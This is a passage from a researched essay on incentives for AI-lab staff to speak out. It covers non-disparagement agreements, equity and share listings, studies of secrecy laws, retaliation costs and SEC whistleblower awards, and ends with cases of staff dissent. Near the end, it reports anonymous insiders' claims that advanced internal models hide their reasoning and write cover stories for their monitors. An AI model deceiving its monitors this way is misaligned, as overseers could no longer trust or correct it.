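Different contract terms cover judgements and facts. A non-disparagement agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 would have forbidden Hitzig's and Robinson's essays, and Coxon's remarks about OpenAI, even if they were accurate. An NDA would have forbidden very little of what the five published. The labs therefore made statements like these possible, or at least much safer, when they gave up non-disparagement terms. Nothing in them suggests that confidential evidence of danger now reaches the public more easily.

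OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that same week, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, and the dispute over their dismissal points the other way. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as the company's chief futurist in July, said OpenAI had told the public too little. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he argued that the kind of information involved was crucial to whether the dismissals were justified, 爱范儿 reported. He was right to press the point, because a researcher who took the design of a new model and one who passed on evidence that its safeguards had failed could both break the same rule.

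Whistleblower law would have given the five little protection, since they went straight to the public. Coxon had also seen no violation to report, and he had no job left to protect and no vested Anthropic equity. Legal protection matters more to someone who has evidence of a violation, because showing it to anyone would mean breaking an NDA.

### What the stock-market listings change

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares when Coxon resigned, but so far only Anthropic has done so. The main effect of a listing on people who have already left is that their former employer no longer decides when they can sell. If Sharma kept vested shares when he resigned in February, until November he could sell them only when Anthropic gave him the chance. Hitzig, Kalinowski, Robinson and Coxon still depend on OpenAI for a chance to sell any of its shares they hold.

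A lock-up keeps some of the pressure in place for a while, though that pressure comes more from the market than from the company. A former employee who held $2 million of Anthropic stock at the opening price and could not yet sell it would have lost about $416,000 on paper in the first two days of trading. Ingrid's warning would have cost her much less, about $30,000 on average, through its effect on the share price. Someone waiting to sell might reasonably worry more about an ordinary bad week than about anything she could write, but she might also not want to add to the losses.

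The listing makes leaving look more expensive for current staff. Anthropic's unvested RSUs were worth an average of about $16 million per employee at the offer price, though a few large holdings probably account for much of that. The shares were already valuable, but a public price lets employees see every day what they would lose by resigning, and they can sell new shares soon after they vest. A colleague of Coxon's who reached the same conclusion in December would therefore find it harder to decide whether to resign than he did.

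A stock market listing also creates a problem for anyone who plans to sell their shares before speaking out. American law restricts trading on important information that a person learned in confidence at work. A former employee who knew of a concealed safety failure, sold her shares and then revealed it could be accused of insider trading. Essays like Robinson's carry much less of this risk because they rely mostly on opinions and on incidents already in the news. Someone with hidden evidence might have to keep her shares until the facts came out and accept the resulting fall in their price. The listing would also give her some legal protection, because the federal law that protects whistleblowers at listed companies would cover reports of fraud against shareholders.

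## Studies of share options, secrecy agreements and retaliation in other industries

Only a few dozen people are known to have left AI labs and criticised them. Studies of other industries draw on much larger samples, including hundreds of companies accused of fraud, millions of reviews that workers wrote about their employers, and complaints to the American workplace safety regulator. None of these studies covers an AI lab, so their relevance here depends on how similar the pressures on staff are.

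### Share options at companies accused of fraud

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misstate their accounts give ordinary staff more share options, and whether those options keep staff quiet. Misstated accounts usually inflate the share price, so an employee with options gains while the fraud lasts and would lose money by reporting it, even if nobody punished her.

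The sample was 784 shareholder lawsuits alleging misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, with other companies as a control group. Posner (2016) reports the main averages on a law firm's blog.

| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Accused, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused, after it became public | 1.67% |
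| Control group | 1.62% |
| Accused, during the misreporting, with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |
| Accused, during the misreporting, with no employee whistleblower | 2.44% |

Companies without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than companies where an employee went to regulators or the press. Their staff also held more options in total, equal to 6.14% of the stock compared with 3.47%. The last two averages in the table are both below the 2.49% average for all accused companies, so they presumably come from a smaller sample.

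Call and colleagues tried to rule out other causes with two comparisons. They compared the accused companies with a control group, in case all companies were granting more options in those years. They also compared each accused company with itself in other years, in case companies prone to fraud are always generous with options.

Neither comparison accounts for other changes at a company while it is misreporting. The company may be short of cash, and options let it pay staff without using any. Its managers may also know that the shares are overpriced, which makes options a cheap way to pay staff who don't know. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) tested both explanations for a related pattern, that companies giving staff more options also managed their reported earnings more. Neither explained it. That makes them somewhat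 less likely here too, although the pattern concerned manipulation of earnings rather than silence about it.

The link between options and silence is harder to establish than the link between options and fraud. Large companies tend to grant a smaller percentage of their stock and have more employees who might report wrongdoing, so size could explain part of the gap in these raw averages. Culture is another possible cause. According to Columbia Business School, where Rajgopal teaches, the research found that companies with a culture of "egotism/arrogance" were more likely both to misreport and to use stock-based pay. Staff at such companies might keep quiet whether or not they held options.

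Call and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was "circumstantial", because they could not observe why employees did or did not report. The accounting scholar Richard Sloan agreed in a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. He called the evidence "puzzling in several respects" and asked for more research to rule out other explanations. His caution seems right, particularly about the claim that managers grant options to buy silence. For AI labs, though, managers' motives matter less than whether staff with more equity report less, and the evidence is consistent with their reporting less.

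*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a conference paper, sets out the argument that equity should make people more willing to report, because unchecked fraud can destroy a company and someone who expects to own its shares for a long time has a reason to stop it early. But the paper also cites a 2018 finding by Rose, Brink and Norman that unrestricted stock reduces whistleblowing compared with restricted stock, which the holder cannot yet sell. If that holds at AI labs, staff who must wait years for a tender offer may be keener to get problems fixed than staff who can sell immediately, but they would have more reason to tell a manager than a journalist.

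The pressure that Call and colleagues studied is most like the pressure from keeping shares after leaving. The earlier estimate for Ingrid, the invented engineer, put this pressure at only about $30,000, but employees at ordinary companies have much smaller stakes than hers. If 5,000 employees of a $2 billion company held options on 6.14% of its stock, each would have options on about $25,000 of stock, and the options would pay only the rise above a fixed price. If holdings that small can keep people quiet about fraud, Anthropic's average of $44 million per employee could plausibly keep people quiet too.

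However, exposing a fraud almost by definition lowers an inflated share price, while a safety warning may not lower the price at all. Anthropic, for example, still listed its shares ten weeks after Jacob Coxon's posts. Staff at the accused companies also had a legal violation to report, which many worried lab employees do not. The result also applies better to current staff than to leavers, because companies normally grant no options to people who have left.

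### State laws that narrowed secrecy agreements

The American states of California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using employment contracts to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied employee reviews after these changes to see what people say once a secrecy agreement no longer covers it.

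California's law took effect in January 2019. It was the broadest of the three because it named non-disparagement agreements, covered all unlawful acts in the workplace and applied to contracts already signed. New Jersey's law followed in March and covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. The Illinois law took effect in January 2020 and applied only to new contracts that an employer imposed without bargaining.

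The reviews came from Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate an employer from one to five stars and describe its good and bad points. The main analysis used about 3.7 million of them, posted between January 2015 and June 2021. In a separate survey of 33,000 workers, the share with NDAs ranged by industry from 41% in construction to 70% in both finance and professional services.

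Sockin and colleagues used a triple-difference design, which compares the change over time between industries with many and few NDAs, and then compares that difference between states with and without a new law. Simply comparing Californian reviews before and after the law would mislead, because the three states also raised their minimum wages and passed other laws against harassment. The invented figures below show how the design works.

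| Change in average rating after January 2019 | Finance (70% under NDAs) | Construction (41% under NDAs) | Finance minus construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | −0.05 stars | +0.02 stars | −0.07 stars |
| Texas | +0.02 stars | +0.01 stars | +0.01 stars |

A higher minimum wage or a new training rule in California should affect both industries, so subtracting construction from finance removes much of its effect. Subtracting the Texan figure removes whatever was happening to finance nationally. That leaves a fall of 0.08 stars for a difference of 29 percentage points in NDA coverage:

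−0.08 ÷ 0.29 ≈ −0.28 stars if every worker had an NDA

−0.28 × 0.60 ≈ −0.17 stars in an industry with average coverage

The real estimates were close to these, at −0.27 and −0.16. The second is about 5% of the average rating and corresponds to roughly 23 more one-star and 47 fewer five-star ratings per 1,000 reviews. People who reviewed more than one employer gave ratings about 11% lower under the new laws, so the change did not come only from new reviewers.

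The journal PNAS published a revised version in 2026. *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, the research centre where Sojourner works, puts the fall in ratings at about 6%. Mentions of harassment rose 24%, and the section on an employer's bad points grew about 8% longer, while the section on its good points did not change.

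Reviewers also became more willing to identify themselves. In the 2022 draft, the share of negative reviews that left out the writer's job title fell by 23%, which suggests that people were less afraid of retaliation. The change matters because readers find a review more useful when they know the writer's job.

The evidence on reports to government is weaker. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal agency that handles discrimination rose 26%, but the increase among women was not statistically reliable. Complaints that led to workplace safety inspections rose an estimated 43%, but this estimate was also too uncertain to rule out no change. This rise came a year late, when the Covid-19 pandemic had given workers new reasons to complain.

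Only three states changed their laws, so chance could have contributed to the main result too. When Sockin and colleagues reran the analysis 500 times with randomly chosen states, 5% of the runs produced a larger fall than the real one. They found no reliable effect in New Jersey alone. The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, and the researchers could not separate the effect of that from the effect of the change to NDAs.

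Lower ratings could also mean that workplaces had got worse. Sockin and colleagues thought it more likely that people were describing things they had previously kept to themselves, partly because an employer that can no longer hide misconduct has less reason to allow it. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. It reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs, and that employers filled vacancies faster.

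### From employer reviews to AI labs

Some of this applies to AI labs. The fall in ratings was similar for current and former employees, so there is no sign that secrecy agreements stop affecting people once they leave. Glassdoor reviews are also anonymous, which gives the writer some protection. A former lab employee who criticises the company under her own name has more to fear, so an agreement might deter her more.

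The laws protected statements about unlawful conduct, yet ratings also fell for career opportunities and work-life balance. Perhaps many workers heard that they could now speak and didn't check which statements were protected. If so, a law that protects reports of violations might also lead workers to speak about lawful but dangerous decisions. However, an AI researcher with millions of dollars at stake is more likely to ask a lawyer, who would tell her what the law doesn't protect.

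The three laws left trade secrets protected, but someone can describe a bullying manager without revealing one. Safety warnings more often depend on details that an NDA can still lawfully cover. The study is therefore a better guide to what happens when a lab drops a non-disparagement agreement than to what would happen if it relaxed its rules on confidential results. It is an imperfect guide even to the first, because its data could not distinguish non-disparagement agreements from NDAs.

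News coverage of NDAs peaked in the year before the three laws took effect, and controlling for it reduced the main estimates by 20 to 27%. Publicity may also explain part of the criticism that followed OpenAI's release of former staff from their agreements, but that case has no comparison group like Texas.

### Press coverage, settlements and hiring

Employer reviews mainly reach job seekers. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) studied the business press instead. After states weakened NDAs that covered misconduct, affected companies received more coverage than a control group, particularly about legal issues and social responsibility. The articles also became more negative and moved share prices more. They infer that employees were sharing more bad news, which is reasonable, although articles seldom identify all their sources.

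The increase was mostly at companies with many employees and a lot of media coverage. Anthropic and OpenAI each have thousands of employees and attract constant press attention, so journalists might learn a lot from their staff if secrecy rules were looser. The larger price movements also mean that talking to a reporter could cost colleagues money, which might make a lab employee feel disloyal.

None of these studies isolates severance pay, which is what departing Anthropic staff stood to lose under the company's old terms. Evidence from legal settlements is fairly close, because there too an employer pays someone who agrees to keep quiet. California's STAND Act restricts secrecy in settlements over sexual assault and harassment. A policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) reports that researchers did not find the dramatic harms the Act's critics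 had predicted. Most of the people whose views it reports on settlement amounts agreed that the amounts had not dropped.

If employers pay as much without secrecy, they were paying mostly for something other than silence. A lab might likewise be able to remove non-disparagement terms from severance agreements and pay the same. The comparison is loose, because a settlement also ends a lawsuit, and a departing researcher with no legal claim has less to offer in return. The brief also describes how enforced silence could leave survivors isolated, afraid of enforcement and struggling to find work. A researcher who cannot explain why she left a lab might have similar trouble in job interviews.

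Weakening secrecy agreements can also disadvantage the people it is meant to help. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, found that start-ups hired fewer women after states weakened NDAs, apparently because employers saw a greater legal risk. The same companies promoted more women and lost more male managers, so the overall effect on women is hard to judge. An AI lab that could no longer stop its staff from speaking out might avoid hiring people who seemed likely to criticise it. Competition for researchers would discourage that, but a lab could still keep outspoken people away from its most sensitive work, where they would learn the most.

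### When losing a job costs less

An employee who reports a hazard may be fired for it, and unemployment benefits reduce the financial loss. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, used changes in these benefits to study how much the fear of dismissal matters. American states set their own benefits and raise them at different times. If fear keeps people quiet, workers should complain more after a large increase in benefits.

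In a 2020 version of their paper, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos reported that increases in benefits led to more safety complaints to the regulator about individual workplaces. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. Another version, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates in its abstract that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise the number of complaints by 36.9%. This estimate extrapolates from changes in benefits to a far stronger protection, and it does not appear in the 2020 abstract.

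The study's explanation is fairly convincing because the effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls. If the cause had been another change in the states that raised benefits, such as the election of a government that encourages workers to complain, complaints would probably have risen at well-run companies too.

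Benefits matter much less to someone at an AI lab. An extra $50 a week for 26 weeks comes to $1,300, while dismissal would have cost Ingrid $1.44 million of unvested equity. The general finding still seems likely to apply, since people respond to the cost of dismissal and hers was about a thousand times the extra benefits. To reduce that cost in the same way, a lab would have to let dismissed employees keep vesting while someone investigated their complaint.

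A skilled researcher can often find another job within weeks, which makes losing a salary less frightening, but she may still fear blacklisting. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing harmed career prospects in 43 to 57% of their 30 cases, a loss that short-term benefits do little to cover. People who resign usually cannot claim these benefits, so the study has little direct bearing on leavers. It concerns their earlier choice about whether to complain while still employed.

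Fear of losing a job may also affect which complaints people make. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2021) studied the share of harassment charges that the federal agency judged to have merit. That share rose by more than 30% after North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance programme. A 30% rise would, for instance, take the share from 20 charges in every 100 to 26. The share probably rose because people with weaker evidence or less serious complaints stopped filing.

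A bad job market had a similar but much smaller effect. Each additional percentage point of unemployment in a state's industry raised the share of charges with merit by 0.5 to 0.7%, so a five-point rise would raise it by only about 3%. This suggests that being able to find another job easily may not make lab researchers much more willing to speak up.

The North Carolina result is more worrying for AI safety. A harassment charge with weak evidence may be false, or it may be true but hard to prove. Many warnings about AI are also hard to prove. If lab staff behave like the workers in North Carolina, fear of losing money would suppress such warnings before it suppressed reports of a clear violation.

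## Whether paying whistleblowers works

Governments can also encourage people to speak by offering whistleblower awards, which are payments from a public body to people whose reports lead to a penalty. In the earlier model of Ingrid's decision, an award helps offset the equity, legal, career and social risks of speaking, so a large enough one could persuade her to report a violation even if the lab threatened her shares.

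### How the SEC pays for information

The SEC, the investment regulator that received the complaint about OpenAI's contracts, runs the best-known American programme, which Congress created in 2010. A Senate committee wrote at the time that whistleblowers risked "career suicide" and needed ample rewards (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the rules for whistleblower awards. A person must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The SEC then pays 10 to 30% of the money it collects. If a 30% award would be $5 million or less, the whistleblower normally gets that amount. For larger awards, the SEC considers how useful the information was and how much the person helped. It may pay more to people who also reported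 the problem inside their company, and less to those who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it.

The award depends on how much the SEC collects, not how much it orders a company to pay. In fiscal 2025, the SEC granted an award to one person whose information had saved investigators a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it had not collected any money when it made the decision.

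| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | People given awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The first three rows come from Wang, and the last from Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The payments behind the averages varied widely. According to Wang, three people had received nearly 90% of that year's money by August 2026, and 14 had received less than $500,000 each.

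Most people who send the SEC a tip get nothing. In fiscal 2024 it received about 24,980 tips and made one award for every 530. This ratio makes the odds look worse than they are for a serious insider, because two people sent more than 14,000 of those tips, as well as about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 in fiscal 2025. The success rate among people who applied for an award is a better guide. In fiscal 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 people and refused 275, so about 15% succeeded. In the next three months it refused all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

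### How large should an award be?

In *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), the law professor Yehonatan Givati used an economic model to find the smallest reward that would deter companies from breaking the law. Givati concluded that the reward should rise with the violator's gain, the whistleblower's personal losses, and the chance that a true report will fail.

The size of the reward needed to deter a violation depends on how large the violator's gain is relative to the penalty. Suppose a lab would save $10 million by skipping a required test. If the fine is $40 million, skipping the test becomes unprofitable once the chance of punishment passes 25%. If the fine is only $12.5 million, the chance has to pass 80%, so the government must pay more to make a report that likely. If the fine is less than $10 million, the lab profits even if it is certain to be caught, so no whistleblower reward can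 deter it.

A person with more to lose by reporting needs more persuading, so the reward has to be larger. In an example that suits AI labs well, Givati suggests that a young start-up employee may need a larger reward than a car company employee near retirement, because the younger one has more future earnings at risk.

His earlier article, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), found that the best reward does not always rise with how much the whistleblower stands to lose, probably because a reward big enough to persuade someone with a great deal to lose can cost more than the extra deterrence is worth. Beri and Baker cite the article for the simpler rule that the reward should rise with the potential loss. They use it to argue that, unless the penalties are very high, AI whistleblowers should get a larger share than the SEC pays. Their conclusion is reasonable for someone like Ingrid,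 but it may not hold for an early employee with $100 million in shares.

Rewards may also tempt people to make false reports. These do the most harm when they succeed, because a company that expects to be fined whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. If an honest lab has a 5% chance of a wrongful fine and a dishonest one has a 30% chance of a deserved fine, breaking the law adds 25 percentage points of risk. If the chance of a wrongful fine rises to 20%, breaking the law adds only 10 points. Givati argued in 2017 for larger rewards, because they bring in more true reports than false ones. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, another theoretical paper, adds that larger rewards need tougher punishment for false reports, and courts accurate enough to distinguish them from true ones.

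Claims about AI safety may be harder to judge accurately than claims about finance. An investigator can compare a company's accounts with its bank records, but experts may honestly disagree about whether a lab tested a model properly. A regulator could more easily judge a claim that the lab skipped a test it had promised to run.

False reports take time to read even when they are unsuccessful. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC's whistleblower office handles tens of thousands of tips a year with only 30 to 50 staff.

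### Did awards bring more fraud to light?

The best-known evidence that awards work comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), who studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The SEC programme did not yet exist, but the False Claims Act already let people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 38% of the frauds in industries where they could win such a payment, compared with 18% in other industries.

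The difference is large, but these are shares of discovered frauds, so they don't show how many more employees came forward. Suppose that in an ordinary industry employees reveal 18 frauds and journalists, auditors and others reveal 82. The employees' share would rise to 38% if they revealed 50 frauds and the others still revealed 82, or if employees still revealed 18 and the others revealed only 29. The industries differ in other ways too. Those that sell to the government, such as health care, keep detailed billing records that give staff more evidence to report.

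Awards may also prevent violations that nobody would otherwise have reported. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for rewards, cites a 2019 study of health-care cases under the False Claims Act, in which Jetson Leder-Luis found that deterrence was worth more than six times the immediate value of enforcement. If that is right, counting awards and tips greatly understates what a programme achieves. But deterrence may be weaker for AI labs, because a health-care company that overbills the government usually has to repay more than it took, while a fine under an AI law might be tiny compared with what a lab gained from the violation.

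### Money and moral motives

Critics of awards worry that payment turns a moral act into a transaction and deters people who would have reported for free. Economists call this crowding out. In the model, crowding out would reduce the value Ingrid places on speaking. If an award worth $300,000 to her on average cut that value from $500,000 to $100,000, she would be less likely to report than with no award.

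Experimental results differ on how often this happens. Beri and Baker rely on Wallmeier's *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (2023), which they call a literature review, although it mainly reports a new experiment and only briefly surveys earlier ones. The laboratory studies it covers mostly favour rewards. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that people reported misconduct more often if they could win a reward, if they could be fined for staying silent, or even if someone told them to report it. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken motives that depend on other people's approval.

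A field experiment by Fiorin, *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, found, however, that rewards can reduce reporting. Employees in an education system could report colleagues who missed work. When employees knew that their reports could have consequences, offering a reward reduced reporting to 10%. When Fiorin promised them that no report would reach the government, a reward raised reporting from 6% to 12%. People apparently disliked being paid to get a colleague into trouble. Another experiment, *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, also found that incentives discourage reporting in some contexts.

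The field experiment deserves more weight than a laboratory game because the reports could harm real colleagues. But it offered people money to accuse someone at their own level, while someone reporting a safety concern at an AI lab would usually be accusing the company or its leaders. The sums would also be far larger. Crowding out is therefore a reason to expect less from small awards at AI labs, because they might offend people without covering their losses. It is a weaker argument against awards of several million dollars.

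Wallmeier's own experiment tested protecting whistleblowers instead of paying them. A manager could embezzle 50 units of money at a cost of 90 to a third party, and an employee could report it. The manager then chose whether to invest in the employee, which could benefit both, or take some of her money. In some rounds employees who reported could not lose money, in others the manager learned of a report only after making this choice, and in others both rules applied. Protection led to more honest reports and less embezzlement, but also to more false reports. When both rules applied, managers cooperated less.

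Wallmeier explains this as a loss of trust. An employee can show loyalty to a manager by staying silent about embezzlement, but not if the manager no longer embezzles. Companies don't need that kind of loyalty. But awards might also make a lab trust its staff less in general and let fewer of them see test results, so fewer people could report a problem.

A very large award could also discourage employees from telling their managers first. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) describes a model in which an early internal warning can prevent a crime. An employee who gives that warning avoids the distress of working for a company that commits the crime, but loses the chance of a reward. If the reward exceeds a certain amount, most employees in the model do not report internally. At an AI lab this could be dangerous, because managers can postpone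 a release within hours while a regulator might need months. The SEC's rules reduce the problem by raising awards for internal reports and cutting them for delay. The SEC cut eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied what had motivated real whistleblowers. They chose 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. They spent an hour and a half to three hours on most cases, using interviews and press reports.

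At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money played some part in 27% of cases. It could have been the sole motive only for Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so the low figure for money doesn't show that awards are ineffective.

Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67% of the whistleblowers. At least 27% faced harassment, at least 20% unjust dismissal, and at least 13% death threats. But whistleblowing helped the careers of 17 to 30%.

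At least 77% of the 30 whistleblowers reported while they still worked for the organisation. If AI labs are similar, most potential whistleblowers have unvested as well as vested equity to lose, and a rule that only stops labs from threatening former staff would come too late for them. Half of the 30 first reported internally, but at least 83% made their last report outside the organisation. Many had presumably found that their managers would not act.

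The sample includes only people who spoke up, so moral motives may not be what set them apart from colleagues who kept quiet. If 87% of those colleagues also thought the conduct was wrong, moral concern would not explain why only some people spoke up. Beri and Baker knew of this problem and looked for information about silent colleagues, but found too little to publish.

Famous cases also tend to be successful ones, so the sample is weak evidence about people who were ignored. The sample probably understates the role of money too. The SEC protects its whistleblowers' identities, so someone who reported quietly and collected $5 million is unlikely to appear on a public list. Only 13% of the 30 sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to the same bias.

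The sample is also small. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true share with a financial motive could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%. Beri and Baker point out that an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found mainly moral motives, although those people could claim a share of the money recovered. That study adds only a little support, because people who may collect a large payment have an obvious reason to say they acted on principle.

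### What penalty would match $2 million?

Ingrid left her lab with $2 million of vested equity. Suppose she is certain to lose it if she reports a violation, and an award programme pays at the SEC's rates. To replace her loss, the penalty would have to be

$2,000,000 ÷ 0.30 ≈ $6.7 million at the highest rate

$2,000,000 ÷ 0.10 = $20 million at the lowest

Ingrid might think the loss is only a possibility, and she cannot count on an award. The table uses the 15% success rate of SEC applicants in fiscal 2025 as a rough estimate of her chance of being paid.

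| What Ingrid risks | Chance of an award | Penalty needed at 30% | Penalty needed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of $2 million | 100% | $6.7 million | $20 million |
| Certain loss of $2 million | 15% | $44 million | $133 million |
| 20% chance of losing $2 million | 100% | $1.3 million | $4 million |
| 20% chance of losing $2 million | 15% | $8.9 million | $27 million |

The 15% figure understates the chance of an award for someone with strong evidence, because many applicants had weak claims. But it overstates the chance that a tip leads to an award, because people can apply only after the SEC has won a case, and most tips never lead to one. The table also leaves out Ingrid's other losses and any aversion to risk, both of which would raise the penalties needed. If she reported before leaving and also lost her $1.44 million of unvested equity, even a guaranteed award would cover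 her losses only if the penalty were $11.5 million to $34 million. For someone with $44 million in shares, the average at Anthropic, the penalty would have to be $147 million to $440 million.

An award can work without covering the whole loss, because most whistleblowers also have moral reasons to report. Ingrid would give up $500,000 to warn the public. If she would give up as much to report to a regulator, and a 20% chance of losing her equity brings her total cost to $650,000, an award worth $150,000 on average would be enough. If she has a 15% chance of being paid, the award itself would have to be $1 million, which would require a penalty of $3.3 million to $10 million. Awards are therefore most likely to change the decisions of people who are already close to reporting.

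American fines for breaking AI safety laws are mostly below even these figures. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state pays whistleblowers awards under these laws. If California did so at the SEC's rates, a maximum fine would bring Ingrid between $100,000 and $300,000, at most 15% of the $2 million she stood to lose. Even with 30% awards, the lab would have to receive the maximum fine for seven violations before she recovered that sum. Under the SEC's rules, she would get nothing for a single violation, because the sanctions must exceed $1 million.

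European fines could fund large whistleblower awards, but the EU does not pay whistleblowers a share. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A 10% award from that fine would be $60 million.

For now, the most promising way for an American lab employee to earn an award is to report that the lab misled investors. This route is more relevant since Anthropic listed its shares, because a false statement about safety tests could deceive shareholders. The SEC won orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, when it brought 235 standalone cases (SEC, 2026). The average of about $4.7 million per case would support an award of $470,000 to $1.4 million. A few large cases probably raise that average, but a serious fraud at a company of Anthropic's size could lead to a much bigger penalty.

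People who report a genuine violation might still receive nothing, as the complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements shows. At the rate the SEC later applied to Foot Locker, OpenAI's fine would have been about $500,000. This is below the $1 million threshold for an award, so the people who complained would not have qualified on that case alone.

Most of the departing staff who spoke publicly in 2026 would not have qualified either. The SEC pays only for information submitted to it that leads to sanctions, so an essay or a post on X earns nothing by itself. If an employee knew that her lab had inflated its revenue and was about to release a dangerous but legal model, the SEC could pay her only for reporting the inflated revenue. Beri and Baker's proposed award office for AI would have the same limit unless legislators first made the dangerous conduct illegal.

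## Dissent among staff who stay, and company reporting channels

An employee who speaks out while still at a lab can lose more than one who has left, because the lab can end her vesting by dismissing her. At Anthropic's offer price, unvested RSUs averaged about $16 million per employee. If someone with that much unvested stock thinks a public warning carries a 10% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $1.6 million. Telling a reporter anonymously might cut the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $160,000.

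Insiders seem to prefer anonymity. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* documents 16 anonymous reports from inside AI labs and big technology companies, but only six named whistleblowers.

### More than two dozen anonymous sources

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios published the story on 24 November 2026, six days after Anthropic priced its shares. It relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use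 only.

Accounts from so many people are good evidence that serious concern exists inside both companies, since the sources are unlikely to have all invented the same story, but they are poor evidence of how common the concern is. Some of the sources worked elsewhere, and Mills did not say how many came from each company. If Anthropic and OpenAI have 10,000 employees between them, two dozen would be about one in 400. "Many employees" was also the sources' impression of their colleagues' views, and worried people may talk mostly to each other.

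The most alarming technical claim was that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An outsider cannot check this without test results. Anonymous sources can provide firmer evidence. More than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X disclosed internal documents for a Washington Post story on xAI in February 2026, according to AIWI. The story reported that the safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, a claim the company could confirm or deny. But copying documents makes a source easier to identify and usually breaches an NDA.

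OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied that its staff had these fears. Anthropic's first point is a good answer to people who want to keep dangerous models in-house, because the models behind the Hugging Face break-in were unreleased.

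Some employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. In their replies, both companies said that safety work might slow them down, but outsiders cannot tell what either would do if a delay became very expensive. The employees may have stayed anonymous more because they criticized executives than because they warned about AI. Sam Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace, so an employee could say that AI was moving too fast without contradicting her chief executive. Saying that he was out of touch, or describing an unreleased model, would be riskier.

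### Evan Hubinger's agreement with Coxon

Within a day of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X under his own name that "Jacob is correct here", and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Stanciuc quotes another post in which Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He meant that nobody there knew how to make an AI far more capable than people reliably do what people intend.

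Anthropic does not appear to have punished him, and later that month he wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". His case shows that a senior employee can give a serious public warning and keep his job. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to someone more junior, or someone with a complaint about Anthropic's conduct. Hubinger defended the company's intentions, and Amodei also said he mostly agreed with Coxon. Dismissing the head of alignment science that week would have damaged Anthropic more than his posts did.

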